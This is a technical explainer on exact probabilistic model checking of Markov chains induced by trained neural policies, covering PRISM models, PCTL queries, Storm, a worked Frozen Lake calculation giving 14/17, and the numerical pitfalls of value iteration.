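# Exact Model Checking of Markov Chains Induced by Trained Neural Policies

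## Decision processes, policies and the Markov chains they induce

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave in a given way, for example to reach an unsafe state or to finish a job within twenty steps. It works on a mathematical model that gives every chance event an explicit probability, and it accounts for all possible courses of events in that model, whereas a test covers only the runs that someone tried. Computer scientists developed it for systems such as communication protocols and unreliable hardware. More recently they have applied it to neural networks that choose actions, such as a network that steers a robot or decides when to repair a bridge.

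A network of this kind is a rule for picking the next action. Its probability of failure depends on the environment, since the same rule can be safe on a dry road and dangerous on ice. The analysis therefore starts with a model of the environment that leaves the choice of action open, then uses the network to fix that choice. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. The chain has a definite probability of failure.

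Training does not provide that number. It rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones, and the resulting network trades them off. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal without a collision. A penalty discourages collisions, but it cannot enforce a requirement such as reaching the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99.

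Most of the model-checking methods are much older than the neural policies they are now applied to. The first algorithms date from around 1990, and PCTL, the logic most people use to write such requirements, dates from 1994. PRISM became one of the main tools, and Storm was released as open-source software in 2017 after five years of development (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *COOL-MC* that they knew of no mature tool that tightly integrated exact model checking with deep reinforcement learning. They released a tool of the same name that connects trained networks to Storm. MoGym, a related tool built on a different model checker, appeared the same year.

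### The environment, with its choices open

The model of the environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a finite set of states $S$ with an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions $Act$, and a transition function $Tr$. For each action $a$ available in state $s$, $Tr(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over next states, and $Tr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. If $a$ is unavailable in $s$, $Tr(s,a)$ is undefined. A labelling function attaches names such as *goal* or *collision* to states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair. The MDP does not specify which of the available actions is taken.

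"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Modellers therefore put any other relevant information into the state. If a taxi's remaining fuel affects where it can go, the state includes fuel as well as position. Each added variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values that variable can take.

Writing out a large MDP state by state is tedious, so people commonly describe it in the PRISM language, which the tools PRISM and Storm both read. The small model below takes its states and probabilities from an example in *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a paper on bridge maintenance, but changes the reward and adds a story. A robot with a limited battery sets out to deliver a parcel. In state 0 the robot is at the depot, in state 1 it is halfway, in state 2 it has delivered the parcel, and in state 3 its battery is flat.

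```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [a0]  s=0  -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);
  [a1]  s=0  -> 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.6:(s'=3);
  [a0]  s=1  -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [end] s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "goal"  = s=2;
label "empty" = s=3;

rewards "steps"
  s<2 : 1;
endrewards
```

The line after `module` declares one variable with four possible values, so the model has four states. Each line with an arrow is a *guarded command*. The name in square brackets is the action, and the condition before the arrow is the *guard*. The command is available in exactly the states where the guard is true. The *updates* follow the arrow, each with its probability, and `s'` stands for the value of `s` after the step. In the first command, action a0, taken at the depot, brings the robot halfway with probability 0.7 and all the way to the customer with probability 0.3. The probabilities within one command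 have to add up to 1.

The second command has the same guard as the first, which is how a choice is written in the language, so both a0 and a1 are available in state 0. Only a0 is available in state 1. The `end` command makes the two final states loop back to themselves, because every state needs an outgoing transition. If a modeller forgets one, PRISM adds the loop and prints a warning, since a missing transition is often a mistake in the model.

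A *label* names the set of states that satisfy a condition, so we can write "goal" instead of `s=2` in later questions. The reward structure at the bottom gives 1 for each visit to state 0 or state 1. The rewards along a run add up to the number of steps before the run ends.

### Policies, and what remains once one is fixed

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, in which the rule may use the whole history of the run. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state. It is *deterministic* if it always picks the same action in a given state, which makes it a function $\pi: S \to Act$. A *stochastic* policy instead maps each state to a probability distribution over actions and draws an action from it. A robot with a deterministic policy can still end up in different places on different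 runs, because the environment is still random.

A neural network can serve as a memoryless policy by taking the state's variables as input and outputting one number per action. Choosing the action with the largest number gives a deterministic policy, and turning the numbers into probabilities gives a stochastic one. Reinforcement learning runs the network in an environment, usually a simulated one, and records the states and rewards that follow its actions. It then adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t\, rew(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

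Suppose that a trained network, given state 0, produces its largest output for a0. The command for a1 then plays no further part, and every state has exactly one distribution over next states:

| From | to 0 | to 1 | to 2 (goal) | to 3 (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is the discrete-time Markov chain that the policy *induces* in the MDP. For a deterministic policy, each entry is $P^{\pi}(s,s') = Tr(s,\pi(s),s')$. For a stochastic policy, each entry is the average of the transition probabilities over the actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. A network that selected a1 would induce a different chain from the same environment, with 0, 0.4, 0, 0.6 as its first row.

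Each run of a chain has a probability, and in this example the probabilities of the runs that end in delivery can be added by hand. With a0, the robot delivers directly with probability 0.3 or by way of the halfway point with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, for a total of 0.86. With a1, it can deliver only by way of the halfway point, so the total is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Most chains contain loops and therefore have infinitely many runs, so a model checker solves a system of equations instead.

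A chain's *reachable* states are those it enters with positive probability from the initial state. All four states of the toy model are reachable. In a larger model, the policy may leave whole regions of the environment unreachable. COOL-MC avoids building these regions by starting at the initial state, querying the policy at each state it reaches, and adding only the states that the chosen action can lead to.

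### Stating the event: PCTL

The probability that the robot delivers the parcel at some point is 0.86. More complicated events need to be stated precisely, and *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) does this with two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a single state. It can be a label, a condition such as `s=2`, or a combination of these with "and" and "not". A path formula is true or false of a whole run, which is an infinite sequence of states. The table shows the main path formulas in PRISM's notation, with their probabilities in the two chains that the robot's policies induce.

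| Path formula | A run fulfils it if | With a0 | With a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `X s=1` (next) | its second state is state 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| `F "goal"` (eventually) | it reaches the goal at some point | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| `F<=1 "goal"` (step-bounded eventually) | it reaches the goal within one step | 0.3 | 0 |
| `s!=1 U "empty"` (until) | the battery goes flat, and the robot has not been in state 1 before that | 0 | 0.6 |

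Research papers often write ◇ for `F`. "Eventually" is a special case of "until", since `F "goal"` means the same as `true U "goal"`. The last row shows zero for a0 even though 30% of runs go straight to the goal and never visit state 1. Those runs don't satisfy the formula because "until" requires its second half to come true eventually.

The probability operator P bounds the probability of a path formula. `P>=0.8 [ F "goal" ]` is true in a state if the runs that start there reach the goal with probability at least 0.8. In state 0 it holds for the a0 chain and fails for the a1 chain. The result is a state formula, so one can nest it inside another. `P>=1 [ X P>=0.5 [ F "goal" ] ]` requires that after one step the robot has at least an even chance of delivering. This holds for a0 but fails for a1, which often drains the battery in the first step.

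Every PCTL formula is either true or false, but in practice people usually want the probability itself. Tools can compute it with a *query* such as `P=? [ F "goal" ]`, which might return 0.86. Gross (2025) notes in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such a query is not formally part of PCTL. It is more useful than a yes or no because the returned value can be checked against any bound. For example, a policy with a probability of 0.86 meets a requirement of at least 0.8 but not one of at least 0.9.

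Another extension is the reward query. `R=? [ F s>=2 ]` returns the expected reward collected before the run reaches a final state. Here that is the expected number of steps, which is 1.7 with a0 and 1.4 with a1. The worse policy finishes sooner, mostly by running out of power. Storm's documentation includes an example with loops, a 13-state chain that simulates a six-sided die using only a fair coin. Storm returns 0.1666666667 for the probability of rolling a one and 3.666666667 (11/3) for the expected number of coin flips.

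The PRISM manual defines the expected reward up to a target as infinite whenever the chain reaches that target with probability below 1. Under both of the robot's policies, some runs never reach the goal, so `R=? [ F "goal" ]` is infinite for both. Placing a reward on the goal state doesn't help, because the definition leaves out the target state's reward, and a total over the whole run would grow without limit while the robot stays at the goal. The sum also has no discount factor, so even a finite result can differ from the quantity that training maximised.

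### The best policy, this policy, or a sample of runs

"The probability of reaching the goal" can mean three different things, and it matters which one a published figure refers to.

Checking the *full model* means leaving all actions open and computing the best and worst values over all policies, without using the network. The queries are `Pmax=?` and `Pmin=?`, which return 0.86 and 0.32 for the robot. As Gross points out in the weight-space paper, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the extreme value for "eventually" and "until", so a policy with memory or randomness can't beat the maximum.

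A plain `P=?` query makes no sense on a full model, and Storm stops with an error if a user tries it. Storm's documentation demonstrates this on a protocol in which four processes elect a leader. The model does not fix the order in which the processes act, so the user has to specify a minimum or a maximum. Over all possible orders, the minimum probability of electing a leader within 40 steps is 0.3828125, or 49/128.

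The same issue is harder to notice in formulas with a bound. On an MDP, `P>=0.8 [ F "goal" ]` is true only if it holds under every policy, so the tool compares the minimum probability, 0.32, with the bound and returns false. The same formula is true on the chain induced by a0.

Checking the *induced chain* gives the value of one particular policy, and so shows how safe a trained network is. Checking the full model gives the best possible value for comparison. A network that picks a1 falls 0.54 short of that value, so more training could improve it. If the requirement is 0.9, however, even the best policy falls short, so no training will help and the robot needs a bigger battery.

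A neural policy can be worth checking even though the full model yields the best policy outright. There is no good reason to use a network for a model of four states, but a larger model can exhaust a computer's memory because it contains every action in every state, while the chain of a single policy still fits. The best policy for one query may also be poor by other measures, and often the network already exists and the question is whether to use it.

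*Simulation* estimates the probability of reaching the goal by drawing runs at random and counting how many reach it. The accuracy depends on the number of runs. One of the methods in PRISM uses the formula $N = \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, where $N$ runs are enough for the estimate to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, except with probability $\delta$. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.01 requires about 18,400 runs, and an error of 0.001 requires about 1.84 million. Simulation works well for a probability like 0.86 but much less well for rare accidents. If one run in 100,000 ends in disaster, a sample of 18,400 will most likely contain no disasters, and the estimate will be zero.

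The value computed on the chain has a small numerical error but no sampling error. Simulation, however, steps through the model without holding all of it in memory, so it still works when the chain is too large to build.

Simulating an MDP also requires a policy, because random runs are undefined until the choices are resolved. Without one, PRISM prints a warning and picks among the available options with equal probability. For the robot, the resulting estimate would settle near 0.59, which is halfway between the values for the two deterministic policies and therefore wrong for both.

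All three numbers describe the model. If the true chance of getting from the halfway point to the customer is 0.6 rather than 0.8, then 0.86 is wrong too, however precisely a tool computed it.

### Why the size of the network does not matter

To build the induced chain, a tool needs only one thing from the network, which is its output in each reachable state that offers a choice of actions. For the robot, the tool feeds state 0 to the network and reads off the preferred action. A larger network takes longer to return each output, but its size adds no states to the chain, and two networks that pick the same actions everywhere induce the same chain. This is why Gross and colleagues could take the trained policy "exactly as is", whatever its architecture.

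Other methods analyse the network's internal computations. Bacci and Parker, with co-workers, published several between 2020 and 2022, some of which translate the network's arithmetic into the constraints of an optimisation problem. Gross and Spieker (2024) write in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such methods scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons. But the methods can handle continuous quantities such as speed or angle, and can give guarantees for a whole region of starting points at once.

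Querying the network state by state requires finitely many states and actions and a memoryless policy, meaning one whose action, or probability distribution over actions, depends only on the current state. A lookup table, a quantum circuit or a language model can replace the neural network if it meets this condition. The practical limit is the number of reachable states.

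## Frozen Lake: a trained network's risk computed step by step

The delivery robot never returned to a place it had left, so it had few enough successful runs to list them and add up their probabilities. Frozen Lake, a standard reinforcement learning exercise on a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes, is one of the smallest environments in which an agent can go back and forth. Gross and colleagues used it in 2022 to demonstrate COOL-MC on a trained network, and the case is small enough to reproduce Storm's figures by hand.

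### The lake

The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a frisbee in the bottom right corner. The documentation page Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake* numbers the cells row by row:

```
 0 start    1          2          3
 4          5 hole     6          7 hole
 8          9         10         11 hole
12 hole    13         14         15 goal
```

In each cell the agent chooses left, right, up or down. Because of the ice, it moves in the chosen direction with probability only 1/3. With probability 1/3 each, it slips to one of the two perpendicular sides instead. It never moves in the direction opposite to its choice. A move that would leave the grid keeps the agent where it is. In the PRISM language, the choice of left in cell 6 could look like this:

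```
[left] s=6 -> 1/3:(s'=5) + 1/3:(s'=2) + 1/3:(s'=10);
```

The model has one more state than the grid has cells. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), which tests language models on the same grid, describes this extra state, state 16, as the *absorbing* state that follows a fall, which the agent never leaves. In the calculation below, the goal also leads to state 16.

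Gross and colleagues report 17 states and 152 transitions for the full model, and a count by hand gives the same numbers. Nine of the eleven open cells have four actions with three possible outcomes each, for a total of 108 transitions. The other two, corner cells 0 and 3, have only ten transitions each, because an action toward one wall can slip toward the other, and both outcomes leave the agent in the same cell. The four holes, the goal and state 16 each have four actions with a single outcome, which adds the remaining 24 transitions.

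### What the trained network does

The network had four layers and learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action. It trained for 100,000 episodes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the frisbee and 0 otherwise. Gross and colleagues then asked whether it had learned to allow for the ice.

The induced Markov chain has 14 states and 34 transitions. From the start, the agent ends in the water with probability 0.18. It falls in only from cell 6, where the network chooses left. The agent reaches cell 9 with probability 1, and if it slips from there to cell 10, its chance of reaching the frisbee is 0.76.

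The paper's text names only two of the network's choices, left in cell 6 and down in cell 9. The following policy is a reconstruction that fits all the findings:

```
 0 left     1 up       2 up       3 up
 4 left     5 hole     6 left     7 hole
 8 up       9 down    10 left    11 hole
12 hole    13 right   14 down    15 goal
```

In every open cell with exactly one hole next to it (1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 and 13), the agent chooses the action that points directly away from the hole. This is the only action that can't take it into the hole, and the agent relies on slipping sideways to make progress. Many of these choices therefore look wrong. In cell 4, which has a hole on its right, the agent pushes against the left wall, and in cell 8 it heads back towards the start. Cell 6 lies between two holes. Up and down would each risk both, for a 2/3 chance of falling, while left risks only the hole on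 the left.

Only this policy fits the findings. Since the agent falls only from cell 6, the seven cells next to one hole must have the safe action. That leaves cells 0, 2 and 14, which have no hole beside them. A chain of 14 states must contain every state except the holes 7, 11 and 12, and the total of 34 transitions means that cell 0 has only two outcomes, so its action is left or up. With up, the agent could leave the top row only through cell 6, where it might fall before reaching cell 9. The action in cell 0 is therefore left. The action in cell 2 must be up or down for the agent to be able to visit both 1 and 3. The action in cell 14 can be anything except left, which never leads to the goal. Of the six remaining combinations, only up in cell 2 with down in cell 14 gives a water risk of 0.18. The other five give between 0.22 and 0.36.

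### Building the chain from cell 0

The tool starts with a list of states to explore that contains only cell 0. It queries the network in each state it reaches and adds any new next states to the list. The construction ends when the list is empty.

| State explored | Action | Next states | Newly found | Transitions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 (2/3), 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | left | 0, 4, 8 | 8 | 5 |
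| 8 | up | 4, 8, 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 | down | 8, 10, 13 | 10, 13 | 11 |
| 10 | left | 6, 9, 14 | 6, 14 | 14 |
| 13 | right | 9, 13, 14 | none | 17 |
| 6 | left | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5 | 20 |
| 14 | down | 13, 14, 15 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 | up | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 26 |
| 5 | none (hole) | 16 | 16 | 27 |
| 15 | none (goal) | 16 | none | 28 |
| 1 | up | 0, 1, 2 | none | 31 |
| 3 | up | 2, 3 (2/3) | none | 33 |
| 16 | none | 16 | none | 34 |

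If a state has three next states, each has probability 1/3. In cell 0, the intended move and the upward slip both hit a wall, so the agent stays there with probability 2/3.

The table has 14 rows and ends at 34 transitions, as in the paper. Holes 7, 11 and 12 never appear because no action the network takes in a reachable cell can lead to them. The reduction of three states is trivial here, but the number of transitions falls from 152 to 34.

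### The graph search

The query is `P=? [ F s=15 ]`, the probability of ever reaching the goal. Before doing any arithmetic, a model checker finds the states where this probability is exactly 0 or 1. This step depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities.

The model checker searches backwards from the goal to find the states with probability 0. Cell 14 can reach the goal directly, cells 10 and 13 can reach 14, cells 6 and 9 can reach 10, and so on. The search finds every open cell and misses only the hole at 5 and state 16, so those two have probability 0.

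A second backward search finds the states that reach the goal with probability 1. It starts from the states with probability 0 and marks every state that can reach one of them without passing through the goal. The states left unmarked have probability 1. Cell 6 can reach the hole, cell 10 can reach cell 6, and cell 9 can reach cell 10. Continuing this way, the search marks all eleven open cells, so only the goal has probability 1.

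The second search is useful for a different target, `F s=9`, for which states 5, 15 and 16 have probability 0. From cell 0, the agent can move only among cells 0, 4 and 8 until it enters cell 9. The search therefore leaves these three cells unmarked, so the paper's finding that the agent reaches cell 9 with probability 1 requires no arithmetic.

The answer is exactly 1, even though the agent could in principle slip back and forth forever. From any of the three cells, it has at least a 1/27 chance of reaching cell 9 within three moves. The probability that it has not reached cell 9 after $3k$ moves is therefore at most $(26/27)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows.

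### Eleven equations

Let $x_s$ be the probability of reaching the goal from state $s$. The searches have settled that $x_{15}=1$ and $x_5=x_{16}=0$. For every other state, the probability is the average of the probabilities of its next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_0 &= \tfrac23 x_0 + \tfrac13 x_4 & x_1 &= \tfrac13(x_0+x_1+x_2)\\
x_4 &= \tfrac13(x_0+x_4+x_8) & x_2 &= \tfrac13(x_1+x_2+x_3)\\
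x_8 &= \tfrac13(x_4+x_8+x_9) & x_3 &= \tfrac13 x_2 + \tfrac23 x_3\\
x_9 &= \tfrac13(x_8+x_{10}+x_{13}) & x_6 &= \tfrac13(x_2+x_{10})\\
x_{10} &= \tfrac13(x_6+x_9+x_{14}) & x_{13} &= \tfrac13(x_9+x_{13}+x_{14})\\
x_{14} &= \tfrac13(x_{13}+x_{14}+1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation for cell 6 has only two terms because its third possible next state is the hole, which contributes nothing. The 1 in the last equation comes from the goal.

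*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the general theorem. For the non-target states that can reach the target, the probabilities of reaching it are the unique solution of $\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds the transition probabilities among these states, and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ holds each state's probability of moving directly into the target. On the lake, the only nonzero entry of $\mathbf{b}$ is the 1/3 for cell 14.

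The solution is unique only because the graph search has already removed the states that cannot reach the goal. Without the search, every state except the goal would have an equation. State 16 leads only to itself, so its equation would be $x_{16}=x_{16}$, which any number satisfies. Setting every unknown to 1, including those for the hole and state 16, would then satisfy all the equations. A solver might return that solution, which would wrongly imply that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

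The eleven equations are easy to solve by hand. The top three equations in the first column give $x_0=x_4=x_8=x_9$, and the top three in the second column then give $x_1=x_2=x_3=x_0$. These values are equal because the agent is certain to reach cell 9 from any of these cells, so its chance of success is the same as at cell 9. We call this common value $a$.

Next, the equations for cells 13 and 14 simplify to $2x_{13}=x_{14}+a$ and $2x_{14}=x_{13}+1$. Solving the pair gives

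$$x_{14}=\frac{a+2}{3},\qquad x_{13}=\frac{2a+1}{3}.$$

Since $x_2=a$, the equation for cell 6 becomes $x_6=(a+x_{10})/3$. Putting this and the value of $x_{14}$ into the equation for cell 10 gives $x_{10}=(5a+2)/8$. Only the equation for cell 9 is left, and it simplifies to $2a=x_{10}+x_{13}$:

$$2a=\frac{5a+2}{8}+\frac{2a+1}{3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 17a=14.$$

The agent therefore reaches the frisbee from the start with probability 14/17, or about 0.824. The remaining values follow by substitution. In seventeenths, the whole grid is:

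```
14         14         14         14
14          0 hole     9          0 hole
14         14         13          0 hole
 0 hole    15         16         17 goal
```

The value for cell 10 is 13/17, which rounds to the published 0.76. The agent can reach the goal from every open cell, so by the argument used for cell 9, it ends up at the goal or in the water with probability 1. The water risk from the start is therefore 1 − 14/17 = 3/17, about 0.176, which the paper rounds to 0.18.

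Storm solves the same kind of system for much larger chains. Hensel and colleagues list Gaussian elimination, the systematic version of the substitution above, among its methods. Solving the system once gives the values for all states in the chain, although users usually ask only about the initial state. The documentation in COOL-MC's *MC PIA* repository gives an overview of the trained network by repeating the query `P=? [F WATER=true]` with the agent starting in each cell from 0 to 15, including cells it would never visit from the usual start.

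### Had the network learned to allow for the ice?

Gross and colleagues concluded that the trained policy had learned to account for the ice, since it would not otherwise get to cell 9 safely. A policy that ignores the ice and always follows a shortest path to the frisbee, going down where two paths tie, would succeed every time on firm ground. On the lake, the same equations give it a probability of about 0.045 of reaching the frisbee. In cell 4, for example, it heads down and has a one in three chance of slipping into the hole.

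The network's score during training makes the policy look much worse. The best average over any 100 consecutive episodes was 0.56. An episode scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if not, so one might expect an average near 0.82.

Much of the difference probably comes from exploration. The training settings kept at least one action in ten random so that the network kept trying alternatives. Random actions are risky on this lake, where seven cells have only one safe choice. If one action in ten is drawn uniformly from the four directions, the equations give a success probability of 0.42 for the same policy. An average over 100 such episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, so it would not be surprising for the highest average among so many windows to reach 0.56.

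Gymnasium also ends every episode after 100 moves. The reconstructed policy takes an average of 828/17 (about 49) moves to reach the goal or the hole, and an average of 18 to get from cell 0 to cell 9. Some runs that would have succeeded therefore run out of time. The unbounded query does not account for this limit. Using `F<=100` instead would include it.

Long runs also lower the discounted reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Gross and colleagues used, the policy's expected discounted reward from the start is about 0.54. Deep Q-learning trains the network to estimate this quantity, so even a perfectly trained network would assign about 0.54 to its first move, although that move leads to the frisbee with probability 0.82.

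### From "eventually" to "until"

The algorithm needs only a small change to handle "until". A run satisfies `A U B` if B becomes true at some point and A holds in every state before that. If the agent enters a state where neither A nor B holds before reaching B, the run can no longer satisfy the formula. The model checker can therefore make such a state absorbing by replacing its outgoing transitions with a loop to itself. In the changed chain, "A until B" has the same probability as "eventually B".

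Consider `P=? [ s!=6 U s=15 ]`, the probability of reaching the frisbee without ever entering the dangerous cell 6. With cell 6 absorbing, $x_6$ is 0. Cells 13 and 14 keep the same equations as before, but cell 10 now has $x_{10}=(4a+2)/9$, and the equation for cell 9 becomes

$$2a=\frac{4a+2}{9}+\frac{2a+1}{3}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac58.$$

5/8 of runs (62.5%) reach the goal without visiting cell 6. The other 3/8 (37.5%) visit it, and 9/17 of those still reach the goal. The total probability of reaching the goal is therefore 5/8 + 3/8 × 9/17 = 14/17, as before.

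Making states absorbing also shortens the exploration. What happens after cell 6 or the goal doesn't affect the query's result, so the tool can stop at both. The query then needs only nine states (seven open cells and these two end points) instead of 14. Gross describes Storm using this shortcut on a full model, where it stops exploring at every state where the "until" is already decided.

An agent that moves down from cell 9 can still fall into the water, contrary to a remark in the 2022 paper. Gross and colleagues describe cell 9 as the point where a safe area and an unsafe area meet, and write that an agent that succeeds in moving down from there stays safe for the rest of the way. But the move leads to cell 13, where the network has to choose right to avoid the hole at 12, and choosing right can make the agent slip up to cell 9 again. The "until" query `s!=9 U s=15`, asked from cell 13,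 gives the chance of reaching the goal without returning to cell 9. With cell 9 absorbing, the equations are $2x_{13}=x_{14}$ and $2x_{14}=x_{13}+1$, so the answer is 1/3. Two times out of three the agent returns to cell 9, where it may slip to cell 10 and on to cell 6. Its overall water risk is 2/17 (about 0.12) from cell 13, compared with 3/17 from cell 9.

### No policy does better

Whether a water risk of 18% is the result of poor training depends on the best value over all policies, which Storm computes from the full model. As Hensel and colleagues explain, the equations for a full model have the same form, except that each state takes the maximum over its actions. Readers can use the grid of values above to check by hand whether the network already attains this maximum.

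No alternative action beats the network's choice in any cell. This can be checked by averaging the values of the cells each action can lead to, given here in seventeenths. In cell 14, down gives (16 + 15 + 17)/3 = 16. Right, which heads straight for the frisbee, gives (17 + 13 + 16)/3, or about 15.3, because the agent may slip upward into cell 10. In cell 10, left gives 13 and down gives only 10. In cell 6, left and right both give 9.

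This is enough to prove that no policy can do better, including one that remembers the past or chooses at random. Whatever policy an agent follows, no action raises the grid value of its current cell on average, so the average over runs never exceeds the 14/17 at the start. Runs that have reached the goal count as 1 and no run counts as less than 0, so the share of runs that have reached the goal can't exceed 14/17 either.

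The trained network is thus optimal for reaching the frisbee, and the remaining risk comes from the ice. A requirement of at least 0.8 is achievable on this lake, but training cannot produce a policy that meets one of 0.9. Gross reports a maximum of 0.822 rather than 0.824 because that model uses 0.33 instead of 1/3.

The comparison can also mislead because tied actions aren't always interchangeable. In cell 0 all four actions tie at 14/17, but if up replaces left there and the network's other choices stay the same, the agent can never leave the top row, and its probability of reaching the frisbee drops to 0. The tie means only that choosing up doesn't lower this probability if the agent later switches to another action in cell 0, which a memoryless policy never does.

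An agent that stays in the top row never falls into the water, so the minimum water risk over all policies is 0. This policy is better than the trained network if `P=? [F WATER=true]` is the only measure, even though the network reaches the frisbee 82% of the time.

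## How exact the computed probability is

The value 14/17 for Frozen Lake came from solving the equations by hand with fractions. A model checker normally works with rounded numbers and often approaches the answer in small steps, so its output can differ from the true value, usually by very little. The result is still called exact because the tool analyses the whole chain rather than sampling from it. Gross is more careful and says that Storm computes the probability on the whole chain "up to a small numerical error".

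Storm and PRISM also use the word in a narrower sense. Their "exact" modes calculate with fractions instead of rounded decimals.

### Rounded constants in the model

On Frozen Lake, the largest error comes from the model file. Gross's model gives the intended direction a probability of 0.33 instead of 1/3, so its best possible value is 0.822 rather than 0.8235. The other 0.67 is presumably split evenly between the two sideways slips, at 0.335 each.

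The hand calculation needs only new coefficients. As before, the start has the same value $a$ as cell 9. The equations for cells 13 and 14 now give $x_{13}=0.33+0.67a$, and those for cells 6, 10 and 14 give $x_{10}\approx 0.2509+0.6245a$. Putting both into the equation for cell 9 gives

$$0.665a = 0.33\,x_{13}+0.335\,x_{10}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a\approx 0.8222.$$

The difference of 0.0013 is small, but a requirement that the probability be at least 0.823 holds with 1/3 and fails with 0.33. The modeller has to write 1/3 in the model, because switching the tool to fractions would only give an exact solution for the lake with 0.33.

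Writing 0.33 for all three outcomes would cause a much larger error. One percent of the probability would be lost at every move, and since the agent makes about 49 moves on average, the equations would return 0.54. PRISM checks by default that the probabilities in each command add up to 1, and its manual strongly recommends leaving the check on.

Even a correctly written 1/3 gets rounded when the computer stores it in binary. These errors are tiny, but they can accumulate over a long calculation. Hensel and colleagues give the example of 1/10, which standard double precision stores with an error of about $5\cdot10^{-18}$.

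### When an iterative solver stops too early

*Value iteration* is the standard iterative way to approximate the probability of reaching the target. It starts with value 1 for the target states and 0 for all others. In each round, it replaces the value of every non-target state with the average of its next states' values, weighted by their probabilities. (On a full model, it takes the best such average over the available actions.) After $k$ rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps, so the values rise towards the true ones and never exceed them.

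The rounds could go on forever, so the tool needs a stopping rule. Most tools stop when a round changes no value by more than some threshold, typically $10^{-6}$. The change can be absolute or relative to the new value, and relative is the default in Storm and PRISM. As Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, the threshold has in general no relation to the remaining error. When progress is slow, the values can change very little in a round while still being far from the answer.

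By hand calculation, value iteration with the relative test would stop about 0.00002 below 14/17 on the Frozen Lake chain. That gap is twenty times the threshold but far too small to matter for most purposes.

A chain that changes very slowly is another matter. Take a state that moves to success with probability $5\cdot10^{-8}$, to failure with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true value is 0.5. After $k$ rounds, value iteration has reached

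$$v_k=\tfrac12\left(1-(1-10^{-7})^k\right).$$

The first round raises the value from 0 to $5\cdot10^{-8}$. An absolute test with threshold $10^{-6}$ stops after that round and returns a probability of practically zero. A relative test continues, because the first change is as large as the value. It stops after about 950,000 rounds, when the value is near 0.045, less than a tenth of the true probability.

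With its default settings, PRISM would raise an error after 10,000 rounds instead of printing 0.045. A user who raised the limit far enough would get the wrong number without a warning. Researchers first showed the problem on artificial examples like this one, but Hartmanns and Kaminski note that it has since turned up in benchmarks and real case studies.

### Which solver runs on an induced chain

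According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default for MDPs. An induced chain has no choices left, so its equations are linear and the tools can use general linear solvers. PRISM offers seven iterative methods, including the power method, Jacobi and Gauss-Seidel. Storm can call two outside libraries, or use its own iterative solver or Gaussian elimination. PRISM's manual marks value iteration as the default for MDPs but marks no default in its list of methods for chains. Anyone who needs to know how a probability was computed should therefore select the method explicitly, which both tools allow.

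The choice of method can affect the result. Jacobi first solves each equation for its own unknown, which removes the self-loop in the example above and gives $5\cdot10^{-8}/10^{-7}=0.5$ in a single round. It would fail like value iteration if the chain waited by alternating between two states instead of staying in one. Both statements follow from the formulas, not from published tests. Gaussian elimination has no stopping rule, so only rounding errors remain, but it can take too much time and memory on a large chain.

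### Closing in from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs value iteration twice. One sequence starts from 0 and rises, and the other starts from 1 and falls. The true value always lies between them, so the tool can stop once the gap is small enough. In the slow example, the interval after the first round runs from almost 0 to almost 1, which shows that the result is not yet accurate. The gap takes about 138 million rounds to shrink to $10^{-6}$.

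The upper sequence needs the graph search described for Frozen Lake. Without it, the absorbing state after a fall would keep its starting value of 1, and the upper values would never come down. On a full model, the tool may also have to merge groups of states in which some policy can stay forever, which takes extra memory. Expected rewards are harder because they have no obvious upper limit like the 1 for probabilities. The tool first has to compute a safe starting value, and Hartmanns and Kaminski report that this value is often so high that the computation needs many rounds.

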